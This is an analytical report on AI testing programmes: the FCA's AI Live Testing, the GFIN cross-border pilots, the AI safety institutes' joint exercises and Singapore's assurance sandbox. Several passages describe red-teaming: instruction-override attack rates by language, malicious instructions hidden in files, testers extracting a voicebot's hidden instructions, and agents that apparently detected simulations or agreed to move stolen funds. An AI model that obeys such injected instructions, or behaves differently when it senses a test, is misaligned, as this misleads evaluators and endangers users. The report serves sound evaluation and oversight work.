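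Participants go through three phases, which the bank with the loan-screening system would experience roughly as follows.

1. In discovery, the bank explains what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and which outside suppliers it depends on. The bank, the FCA and Advai then agree on the main risks. One might be that the system refuses too many people who have recently moved to the UK and have a short credit history.
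2. In framework validation, the FCA and Advai assess the bank's plans for testing and monitoring, mainly by asking how well they address those risks. The bank might propose to compare refusal rates for recent arrivals with those for other applicants, and to have underwriters decide a sample of cases again without seeing the system's answer.
3. In testing and evaluation, the bank runs the system with real customers and collects the agreed figures. The parties then assess the findings together.

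The second phase is probably the most valuable. A firm that has chosen a poor measure finds out before customers use the system, and the FCA sees how several firms approach the same problem.

The FCA does not test the underlying models on their own. Towers argues that the risks and benefits of an AI system make sense only for a particular use at a particular firm. This is right for many faults, such as a chatbot that gives good general answers but misstates one bank's fees. The argument is less convincing where several banks buy the same model, because a weakness in that model could affect all of them. If a programme examines each bank separately and confidentially, someone at the FCA would have to notice the pattern.

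### The two groups

The first group joined in October 2025 and the second began testing in April 2026.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
| Uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, customer engagement, help with spending and saving | Support for investment choices, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering, identity checks on customers |

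Scottish Widows, a pensions and insurance company owned by Lloyds, is in both groups. The second group moved further towards systems that act for a customer. With "agentic payments", software decides on or carries out a payment, so an error can cost money before anyone has read the output. The FCA (2026) says the underlying technology ranges from AI agents and small language models to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

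The announcements list the firms and the uses separately, so a customer of Monzo or Barclays cannot tell from them which of the bank's services is being tested, how many people are using it, or how to ask to deal with a person instead. Firms may tell their customers directly.

### How independent is the checking?

Advai gives the programme technical knowledge that the FCA would otherwise have had to build up itself. The firms being tested do not choose Advai, so it has less reason to go easy on them in the hope of being hired again. Some conflict of interest remains, because Advai sells AI assurance and the firms in the programme are the kind of organisation that buys it. Advai, NatWest and Palindrome all responded to the FCA's proposal before joining the programme, Advai as its technical partner and the other two as participants. This overlap is not improper, and few people know both AI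 testing and UK finance.

The firm produces the evidence, which is a greater limit on independence. The FCA "may ask" for monitoring information, whereas the original proposal said firms would be expected to share relevant data. The terms of reference do not provide for Advai to run its own tests on the live system or pick its own sample of decisions. If the bank's monitoring missed a group of wrongly refused applicants, Advai could spot the gap in the monitoring plan but might be unable to find those applicants in the results.

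The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time and, as the supervisor of authorised firms, can use its ordinary legal powers to demand information, so it need not take the operator's word. It is unclear whether the FCA has used these powers in the programme, and doing so would fit poorly with the collaborative approach it has promised.

The FCA also has mixed motives. It has a legal objective to support growth and competitiveness, and applicants must show that their product could contribute to growth. The FCA selects the firms, advises them and may relax rules for them, and it will also judge whether the programme worked.

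Firms remain responsible for compliance throughout. The FCA reminded them in November 2026 that businesses and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This is a sound rule, since a bank could otherwise blame the regulator for a system that the bank chose to release. It also means that completing the programme gives a firm limited protection. If the loan system turned out to discriminate, the bank's discussion of the risk with the FCA might help to show that its managers took reasonable steps, but it would not amount to approval.

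### What the FCA has published so far

The FCA published its promised report on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services*, on 19 October 2026. According to its summary, the report draws on AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, supervision and contact with the industry. In a summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says the guidance concentrates on three areas: the duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and the ability to keep services running when something fails. The firm expects the FCA to look more closely at how companies use AI and advises them to have evidence ready.

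The live tests have contributed to guidance for the whole industry, but how much is unclear. A committee of MPs had already recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, and the FCA had other sources to draw on, so something similar would probably have appeared without live testing. Opinions also differ on how useful the guidance is. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said it explains little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). If he is right, the executives who were waiting to learn what counts as reasonable steps may still not know.

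The evaluation of the programme is late. The FCA first planned it for spring 2026, then postponed it to the end of the year, explaining that live testing can take months. It now expects to publish the evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), the programme's official page. The second group is due to finish testing by the end of 2026.

The announcements of the two groups do not disclose how many customers were involved, how often the systems made errors, whether anyone lost money or whether the FCA granted a waiver. Most importantly for judging the programme, it is not yet clear whether any firm redesigned, delayed or abandoned a system because of the test results.

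The evaluation may not answer all of this. In 2025 the FCA proposed measuring the number of firms that applied and tested, the types of model, their uses, the possible effect on markets and "evidence of positive outcomes for consumers and markets". The first three mostly describe activity. The last is the closest to a measure of safety, but it covers only positive outcomes. Counting harmful errors, and systems that firms changed or withdrew, would give much better evidence of whether the checking worked. The FCA has said that AI Live Testing could become permanent, so the evaluation will inform at least that decision, and the FCA should decide beforehand what result would lead it to end the programme.

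### The proposed AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the UK government announced plans for an AI Growth Lab, which would go further than the FCA can by temporarily relaxing some rules while companies test products in real conditions. Hodge reports that healthcare, professional services, transport and manufacturing would be among the first sectors. Medicine already has its own sandbox, the AI Airlock, but the Growth Lab would work across sectors and focus on cases where the law itself is the obstacle.

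The FCA can waive or modify its own rules, whereas the Growth Lab would need new or amended legislation. The government asked for views on whether it should run the Lab centrally or leave each trial to a lead regulator. It also proposed to license the trials, halt any that broke their terms or created unacceptable risks, and allow fines. In March 2026 Hodge still described the Lab as a plan, with no results to report.

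Allen's objection that sandboxes suspend protections for the public applies more strongly to the Growth Lab than to AI Live Testing, where most rules stay in place. Suppose a law requires a qualified person to approve a decision, and a company wants to let AI make it alone. A trial could help legislators learn whether the requirement still protects anyone. But the people in the trial would lose that protection while it ran, and the company would have a commercial interest in the result. An outside verifier with its own access to the decisions would therefore matter more in the Growth Lab than at the FCA, and Parliament could write that access into the law that creates the Lab.

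## Cross-border pilots by financial regulators and AI safety institutes

A national parliament can guarantee a verifier's access only in its own country. If the bank with the loan-screening system also wants to use it in Singapore, a second regulator will apply its own entry rules and its own standard for an adequate test. In early 2018 the FCA consulted on a "global sandbox", in which a firm could try one product in several countries. This became an early priority of the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), which financial regulators launched in January 2019. Since 2024 a separate network of government institutes has run joint tests of AI models. The financial regulators completed very few of the live trials they wanted, and none of the several exercises the institutes have completed involved live use.

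### The 2019 pilot

Seventeen regulators joined GFIN's first pilot. Firms had one month to apply, and 44 did. Each regulator judged the applications by its own criteria, and selection did not mean regulatory approval, according to Finadium's *FCA announces GFIN cross-border testing pilot next steps*. The regulators picked eight firms and spent about six months helping them write test plans. No firm produced a plan that satisfied every regulator it needed, so the pilot ended without any tests.

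GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020), the network's review of the pilot, describes the pilot's problems. The regulators had assumed that "cross-border testing" needed no definition, but some firms wanted to offer a service between two countries, others wanted to run the same trial in several places, and some only wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator. There was no common application form, so firms filed four to six applications on average and as many as 14. Firms also had no central list of what each regulator supervised, so some applied to authorities with no power over their product.

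Separate authorisation was a harder problem. Many applicants sold "RegTech", software that helps financial firms comply with rules, for example by checking customers' identities. These companies often need a regulated partner, such as a bank, to enter a national sandbox, and several applicants could not find one outside their home market. Other firms were still developing their products. Few large international firms applied, although they would have been best placed to run trials in several countries at once.

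### What the second round changed

The second round opened in October 2020.

| | 2019 pilot | 2020–21 round |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that began test planning | 8 | 9 |
| Firms that ran a live test | 0 | 2 |

This time the regulators agreed on a definition, doubled the application window to two months and published a guide to what each could offer. Firms filled in one application form and one joint test plan. Each firm had a lead regulator, which coordinated the others and answered the firm's questions. GFIN (2020) told applicants that they might need a letter of non-objection from their home regulator if the test involved an activity regulated there.

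These changes saved firms a lot of paperwork but left the entry criteria as they were. The regulators had said from the start that they would not harmonise their rules, so a firm still had to satisfy each regulator in whose market it wanted to test. Only some admitted unauthorised firms. Each extra approval a firm needs lowers its chance of getting them all. If four regulators each independently accepted half of all applicants, only one applicant in 16 would get into all four markets. The single form may also have encouraged firms to apply too widely. The five most popular regulators received 123 requests from the 38 applicants, and some firms named more than a dozen regulators.

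Seven of the nine firms that began planning tests in the Global Financial Innovation Network's (GFIN) cross-border initiative never reached a live test. Some withdrew, and others could not get the regulators to agree to their plans. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) describes regulators who underestimated the work, products that needed unprecedented approvals, and lead regulators who had to follow up with others across time zones during a pandemic. It concludes that agreeing in advance on terms of engagement, staffing, data and confidentiality could have prevented delays.

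The two firms that reached testing were Bedrock AI and Business Reporting – Advisory Group (BR-AG). Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, built a tool that searches company disclosures for signs of misconduct or crisis. It tested the tool with four Canadian regulators, so the trial crossed provincial borders but not national ones. BR-AG, a Polish company, developed sustainability reporting templates. The Bank of Lithuania led that test, with regulators from the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Bermuda.

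The second round therefore worked better than the first, but only one test was international, and neither product made decisions about members of the public. Both were tools for supervision and reporting, a business that many participating jurisdictions do not license. A bank that wanted to screen borrowers in six countries would have had a much harder task.

The regulators used Bedrock's tool themselves, which is a better check than reading a company's summary. They reported that it did in seconds what would take a forensic analyst several hours, but GFIN gives no figures for missed warning signs or false alarms. The regulators wished they had discussed the evaluation criteria more fully before the tests began. The trial influenced Bedrock's decision to start turning its product into a supervision tool for the Ontario regulator.

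### The AI institutes' joint exercises

The institutes' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK coordinates the network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

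| | First exercise, late 2024 | Second exercise, early 2025 | Third exercise, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| Participants | US, UK, Singapore | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual question set | Requests involving crime, privacy or intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; hacking challenges |
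| Languages | 14 for the question set | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |

In the first exercise, institutes from Singapore, the US and the UK gave the same model the same maths problems. Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, the US 96.4% and the UK 94.8%. The US and Singapore had also shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to how much text the model could write and how the software extracted the final answer from it. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

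Debugging could not remove the gap between the countries' scores on the reading test. The model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US, where the team had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. None of these scores is wrong, but with a shared pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed only in the US.

Translation caused further problems in the second exercise, for which the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but for some attacks the gap was large. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese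 and 26.3% in English, so testing only in English would have understated the risk to Japanese users.

An accurately translated prompt can still fail to test what it was meant to test. One Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been lawful there.

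The third exercise tested AI agents, which need tools as well as instructions. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23% for the two agents on fraud and leaks. An agent could fail either by acting unsafely or by being unable to complete a harmless task, so these rates do not measure safety alone. In Farsi, the agents seemed better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files. The Canadian team suspected that this was because the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

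Evaluators also scored similar answers differently. One model gave much the same answer in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, but only the French reviewer thought it detailed enough to act on. In the third exercise, the Canadian and French teams reported different English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1% and 60%, perhaps because only one team counted the runs that nobody could score.

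AI judges, models that score other models' answers, added another source of error. In the second exercise, reviewers in Japan found that 111 of 800 answers to one set of questions were unacceptable, and the AI judge flagged only 52 of those. A country that relied on the judge alone would have reported 6.5% of answers as unacceptable instead of 13.9%. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have hidden some disagreement. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the verdicts separate and added a second judge. The two judges disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

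The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of the three bodies that ran the hacking strand of the third exercise. The AI Office, the UK and Australia varied the instructions, tools, computing budget and randomness to see how these settings affected the results. Most of these changes made little difference, and the choice of test set mattered far more. Simple mistakes also affected the scores. One task told agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

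None of these exercises was a live deployment, and none had an operator or customers. The institutes ran the models themselves, mostly on public test questions. In the fraud and leaks strand the tools were simulated, so no money moved when an agent agreed to transfer stolen funds. Some agents appeared to detect the simulation, including one that generated a false identity and added a warning to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The exercises were meant to improve methods, not to decide whether anyone should release a product.

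The pilots influenced how the institutes work. In July 2026 the institutes' network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers logs, debugging, and the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable.

### Methods, results and permissions

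Countries can cooperate on testing in three ways, each harder than the one before. They can share a test method, accept one another's results, or jointly give a firm permission to operate.

The institutes have made good progress on sharing methods, and so has Singapore's scheme for matching companies with outside testers, some of them from abroad. Sharing a method is relatively easy because no country gives up any power to decide, but getting three maths scores to match still took weekly meetings and an exchange of code.

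An authority that accepts a foreign result is relying on a test it did not run, so it has to trust the verifier, know every setting and believe that local conditions are similar enough. Anyone can recompute a hash, so a British finding that nobody has altered the bank's log should be good enough for Singapore. Singapore would learn much less from a British finding that the system treats recent migrants fairly, because Singapore's migrants have different credit histories and its lenders use different data. National interests can also be an obstacle. NIST (2026) says the US institute will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, and other governments presumably advocate for theirs.

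GFIN did not attempt joint permission, meaning a single decision with effect in several countries. Its members made separate decisions and tried to reach them on a shared timetable, but most firms could not manage even that. National regulators generally have no power to authorise a firm in another country, but EU law can oblige member states to recognise one another's sandboxes.

For most countries, the sensible next step is to accept results on a few narrow points, such as the integrity of records, and leave joint permission until later.

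### What to agree in writing

If the British and Singaporean regulators want to jointly supervise a six-month trial of the bank's loan system, GFIN's experience suggests that they should agree on the terms before the bank starts writing its test plan.

A cross-border pilot first needs a lead authority to receive the bank's reports and coordinate the replies. Each regulator should keep the power to stop the trial in its own country. The pilot agreement should also divide the costs and name the specialists each side will provide. In the second round of cross-border testing by the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), the regulators lacked IT experts and data analysts, and the lead regulators had to make up part of the shortfall.

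Loan applications contain personal data, which many countries restrict firms from sending abroad. The simplest solution is to leave the records where they are, run the same test code in both countries and exchange only the totals. But neither regulator can check the other's totals without seeing the records, so the agreement should let a visiting inspector examine individual records on site.

A confidentiality clause should specify who may see the model, the test questions and the findings, and whether either regulator may use the findings in enforcement. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods and withhold only sensitive details, such as test data that others could misuse. This would be a good default for the trial too, which should also withhold customers' data and the bank's trade secrets.

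Both regulators will need the same record format. Besides the fields of an ordinary decision record, it should include the exact prompts and translations, the model's settings and output limit, the scoring instructions, and the rule for cases that nobody can score. The institutes' results show that any of these can change a score. All times should be in one time zone, or an auditor may put a decision and its review in the wrong order.

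Liability is likely to be the most difficult clause. An FCA promise not to enforce its rules has no force in Singapore, and customers could still sue. The agreement can, however, require the bank and its software supplier to decide before joining who compensates a wrongly refused applicant, under which country's law, and with what insurance.

Finally, each regulator should write down what it will do with the result. Singapore might agree to accept the British check of the logs but measure refusal rates again on its own applicants. Both might agree to halt the trial if the system wrongly refuses more than a set share of applicants. Without such commitments, either regulator could publicly welcome the trial and then ignore the result.

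## Singapore's pairing of AI deployers with outside testers

Singapore introduces companies that use AI to specialist testing firms and leaves each pair to arrange the work. This has brought foreign testers to local AI systems without first asking regulators in several countries to agree on terms. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organise the pairing. Their Global AI Assurance Pilot ran from February to May 2025 and matched 17 operators, which the organisers call deployers, with 16 testers. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. The pilot is separate from the older Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox.

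### The pilot's ground rules

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists five conditions for the pilot. The application had to use at least one large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It had to be live or about to go live, which excluded experiments. Testing was technical only and did not cover a company's procedures. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it, and they had to be independent of whoever built or deployed it.

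The organisers focused on whole applications because most earlier work had looked at models alone, and because the acceptable amount of error depends on the use, with a staff help desk able to tolerate more errors than a hospital.

Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in limited release and one was still in testing. Twelve served staff rather than the public, and twelve kept a person in the loop. Most of the tests were not live. The teams could not use live production data, so they used historical or invented inputs, and in several cases they tested a copy of the application. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the applications treated real customers. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total.

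### Colonoscopy summaries at a hospital

Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on any tissue removed. The model also uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. If it misses a large polyp, the hospital may call the patient back too late. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf accuracy measure and wanted to know whether the scores matched expert judgement.

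SoftServe, a consulting company, tried a more detailed method on about 100 anonymised reports for which experts had already worked out the correct answers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes these steps:

1. The model listed eight facts from each case, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest, in a fixed format.
2. A script compared each fact with the experts' answer.
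3. The script also compared the model's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
4. Another script, with the guidelines written in as rules, checked whether the model's recommendation followed from them.

The error rates are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe disclosed that the recommendation was sometimes right even when the facts behind it were wrong. This can happen when a patient qualifies for an early return on two separate grounds and the model misses one. A test of the recommendation alone would miss this error, which could harm another patient.

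The hospital changed its prompt so that SoftServe could test the facts separately. SoftServe also suggested that the model quote the passage behind each fact and flag facts it was unsure of, but the case study does not report whether the hospital adopted either idea. The case study includes the caveat that 100 reports cannot capture the variety of real ones. A sample of 100 also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the model had made five errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

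### A chatbot at an airport

AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in and transport. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested it. One of them, PRISM Eval of Paris, sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and violence. Another language model graded each answer from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and any answer scoring 3 or more counted as a failure.

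Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated ordinary travellers instead. It used the airport's information to generate about 100 conversations on each topic, and checked them for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. Checking for refusals mattered because a chatbot that refused every question would do very well on PRISM Eval's test but be useless to travellers.

PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get a harmful answer. There is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough, so the airport judged the result against its own expectations. Guardrails AI changed its priorities midway after noticing recurring patterns, which the case study does not identify. PRISM Eval's plan included a follow-up test after improvements, but the public account describes no improvements to AskMax.

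### The standing sandbox and its 2026 cases

On 7 July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which accepts applications at any time and gives each pair up to three months. The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) and the sandbox's web page both report that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies by May 2026. The 30 include the original pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Changi General Hospital returned in 2026 with a different application, a chatbot that gives junior doctors guidance on diagnosis and medication.

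The clearest evidence that a test changed a product comes from one of the 2026 cases, the AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*. The medical school at Nanyang Technological University has a voicebot that plays a patient so that students can practise asking questions and showing empathy. The tester, Knovel Engineering, asked it the same 29 questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice, in English and Chinese. Knovel's staff also suggested false facts to the "patient", announced that the simulation was over, and posed as quality inspectors to obtain the voicebot's hidden instructions. People assessed all the answers.

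The voicebot responded to shouting much as it did to kindness, a serious weakness in a tool for teaching empathy. The school fixed some of the faults and Knovel tested again. The voicebot now resisted manipulation better, but the updates had made its handling of the two languages less stable. Without the second test, the school might have missed this new problem.

Other 2026 cases involved AI agents. Savos, from the recruitment company impress.ai, scores résumés and interviews candidates by chat, with no human involved in the interviews. The AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* explains how the testing firm Asenion used synthetic résumés, including a set that matched the make-up of Singapore's population, to look for bias in the scores. Asenion calculated "impact ratios", which compare how often different groups succeed. If a system selects 40% of men and 30% of women,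 the ratio for women is 0.75. This method can show whether similar résumés get different scores, but not whether Savos picks people who do the job well.

For the interviews, Asenion used hostile prompts and stopped testing a risk as soon as one attack succeeded. If none did, it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no more than 1%, which takes about 300 tests without a failure. Stopping early saves money and suits failures that should never happen. However, it leaves the developer with little idea whether an attack works once in ten attempts or once in 200, so it is hard to tell whether a later fix has helped.

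The case study gives no impact ratios and identifies no specific fix to Savos. It does report changes to how impress.ai develops software. The company trained its whole staff and now requires product plans to set out AI risks and how to reduce them.

Earlybird's accounting agents read invoices, write entries in a company's ledger and match them with bank payments. They store earlier matches and reuse them without analysing them again, so one false match could lead to many more. For the AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, Knovel tested the agents on about 100 documents, blurring or rotating some and hiding malicious instructions in others. The tests covered single tasks and sequences in which one document might affect how the agents handled the next.

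According to the published findings, the agents worked reliably, and the effects of isolated malicious documents did not spread to later work. The case study concludes that AI-assisted accounting has "strong operational maturity". That is a broad conclusion to draw from about 100 documents, with no error rates published.

### How far the test methods can be trusted

Cases labelled by experts are the easiest to interpret, but labelling them takes doctors, lawyers or accountants away from other work. In the pilot, 13 of the 17 deployers reported difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Experts may also need more context than the test provides. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, an account of the company's tests of a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law, reports that small changes in a question could change the correct answer. An evaluator who leaves out the relevant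 circumstances may mark a good answer wrong.

Simulated users can produce thousands of conversations, including rare ones that no expert would think to write, but they may not behave like real people. The testing firm AIDX tested the HealthHub chatbot, which answers the Singaporean public's health questions, with about 500 standard cases and 700 synthetic ones. In the AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025), AIDX reports that hostile synthetic prompts often did not resemble what users type. Testers can use such prompts to show that a failure is possible, but not to estimate how often it will happen in use.

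Finding rare failures also takes more tests than some testers realise. To have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.01% of responses, a tester needs about 92,000 random prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, writing in the pilot's main report, puts the number at about 10,000 per type of risk, but that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Tests can produce too many answers for people to read, so testers often have one language model grade another's answers. Either 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 cases used such a grader (the main report gives both numbers). Before relying on the grader, testers compare its grades with experts' grades on a sample of the same answers, and rewrite its instructions where the two disagree. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of this for AskMax. The last comparison should use answers that weren't used in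 the rewriting, or it will overstate how well the grader works. It should also include answers the grader passed, because any failures the grader missed will be among them.

AI graders can be too lenient, as they were in the AI institutes' joint exercises. UK AISI reported that in the test of agents, the graders missed nuances and inconsistencies that people noticed. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC warns that a grader may also be biased if it comes from the same family as the model it grades, although PwC had not seen this in its own tests. After testing a media analysis tool, AIDX had people review all the outputs before it reported the results. Reviewing every output is much safer, but it gives up part of the saving that justified using a grader.

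The instructions also have to define success precisely, since testers use "faithfulness" for two different measures. One requires the documents to support the answer, while the other only requires that they don't contradict it. If a chatbot tells a traveller that a lounge opens at six and the airport's documents don't mention the opening time, the answer fails the first measure but passes the second.

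AIDX graded HealthHub's answers on a five-point scale, where 1 means that the chatbot fully complied with a dangerous request, and warned that an average score of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. If 12 of 500 answers got the lowest grade and the rest got the highest, the simple average would still round to 4.9. A count of the worst answers would be more useful to a hospital or a regulator than the average.

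Testing the intermediate steps can show where an error began, as it did with the colonoscopy facts. AIDX could not do this with the media tool, AGILTrust, because it saw only inputs and outputs. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*, AIDX could not always tell whether the model, the surrounding software or a safety filter had caused a refusal or a blank analysis. Getting access to intermediate steps takes more work, may expose trade secrets, and is possible only if the application records them. The pilot found that some applications do not keep sufficiently detailed records in live use.

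### The Starter Kit and accreditation

The organisers have tried to turn this experience into a common method. In May 2025 they published the pilot's findings and a draft Starter Kit for consultation, which covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A later version covers five risks. *Lessons from IMDA's LLM Testing Starter Kit*, a commentary by the software company Spritle, lists the fifth as bias in decisions.

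A company using IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* first decides which risks matter and what result it will accept for each. It can treat a risk as a "hard gate", where a single failure is unacceptable, as Asenion did with Savos. The Kit then gives test methods and advice on how much to test and what scores are good enough. IMDA also offers open-source testing software. The Kit does not yet cover AI agents, so the testers of Savos and Earlybird had to devise some of their own methods.

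The Kit is voluntary, even for companies in the sandbox, though the organisers ask participants to explain which parts they found irrelevant. It should make tests easier to compare, but companies that follow it can still set different pass marks.

In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers. Interested firms included AIDX, Asenion, Knovel, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan, all of which had tested applications in the pairing scheme. Connecticut is trying a related idea, state approval of verifiers. Accreditation may help a hospital avoid an incompetent tester, but it does not remove the commercial ties between testers and their clients.

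### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the results

In the pilot, some deployers and testers paired up themselves, and the AI Verify Foundation matched others. In the sandbox, the organisers make introductions, and the deployer chooses its tester after commercial discussions. The organisers don't charge for introductions, but the tester may charge a fee. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says the organisers were working towards paying part of these fees, and that testing in Singapore was one of the criteria. The deployer and the tester also contribute staff time.

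| Application | Deployer's time | Tester's time |
|---|---|---|
| Airport chatbot, PRISM Eval's test | About 50 hours, plus a week for the chatbot's developer | About 50 hours |
| Medical school voicebot | About 1 week | 30 days |
| Hiring agents | About 100 hours | About 120 hours |
| Accounting agents | 3 days | 25 days |
| Media analysis tool | 18 days | 29 days |

Some testers put in far more time than their partners, probably in part because the sandbox lets them find customers and show their skills. They therefore have a reason to keep the deployer happy. In the FCA's programme, by contrast, the regulator hired Advai and the firms under test had no say. Asenion supplied the training materials for impress.ai's staff and expects to keep working with the company. This may well improve Savos, but it makes Asenion less independent in any later test.

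The participants are volunteers who joined the pilot by expressing interest. The sandbox also requires each application to teach the organisers something new, for example about a new industry or type of risk. This is a good way to learn about testing methods, but the 30 cases are a poor sample for estimating how often AI applications fail, since companies that expect an embarrassing result can stay away.

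The organisers did not ask to see the pilot's test results. In the sandbox, the results stay with the deployer and tester unless one of them asks to share the results and the recipient agrees. Participants must publish a case study of the risks, methods, difficulties and effort, but not the results. They have no legal duty to disclose bad results. For example, a patient can learn how SoftServe tested the colonoscopy summaries, but not how often the summaries were wrong.

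The sandbox offers no regulatory approval, certification or relief from rules. Regulators may observe, but a participant can keep them out. A bank that tested its loan-screening system this way would get an outside opinion, and the regulator might never see it.

The organisers' stated aims largely explain why they made the scheme voluntary. They believe generative AI can bring large benefits if companies adopt it widely, and that the difficulty of testing it is a barrier to adoption. They also want to gather experience for eventual technical standards and help a market for testing firms grow. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to let outside testers look for faults. The drawback is that people outside the scheme cannot tell whether the tests kept any unsafe system from release, and none of the case studies described here reports a delayed or withdrawn product. IMDA could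 publish totals without naming companies, such as how many applications failed a test and how many deployers then changed their plans, but it would first have to ask participants for their results.

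## The UK medicines regulator's AI Airlock

In Singapore, Changi General Hospital could let an outside company test its AI summaries without any regulator seeing the results. In the UK, software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer must meet legal requirements before selling it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces these requirements and, since 2024, has also run a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. The sandbox has covered eleven AI products in two phases. Its main aim is to find out where the rules for medical devices do not fit AI.

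### Rules for products that stay the same

Under UK law, a device's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for. The class determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs and who checks it. Manufacturers generally certify their own Class I devices, the lowest-risk group. Devices in higher classes are assessed by an Approved Body, an organisation authorised by the MHRA. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change to a device may have to notify the Approved Body or go through another assessment.

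This suits a product that stays the same for years. An AI product may change every few months, because the manufacturer retrains the model or rewrites its instructions, or because a supplier updates a model inside it. Performance can also decline when the software hasn't changed, which is called model drift, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients. Products built on language models can also invent statements, known as hallucinations, and an invented diagnosis could take a note-taking tool outside its intended purpose.

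### Who runs the Airlock and who gets in

The MHRA runs the programme with the health department, the NHS and Team AB, a coalition of Approved Bodies. A Governance Board oversees it, and a committee of experts advises on each test plan. Members have come from the data protection regulator, the body that writes clinical guidelines, universities and hospitals. In the first phase they all signed confidentiality agreements and declared their interests.

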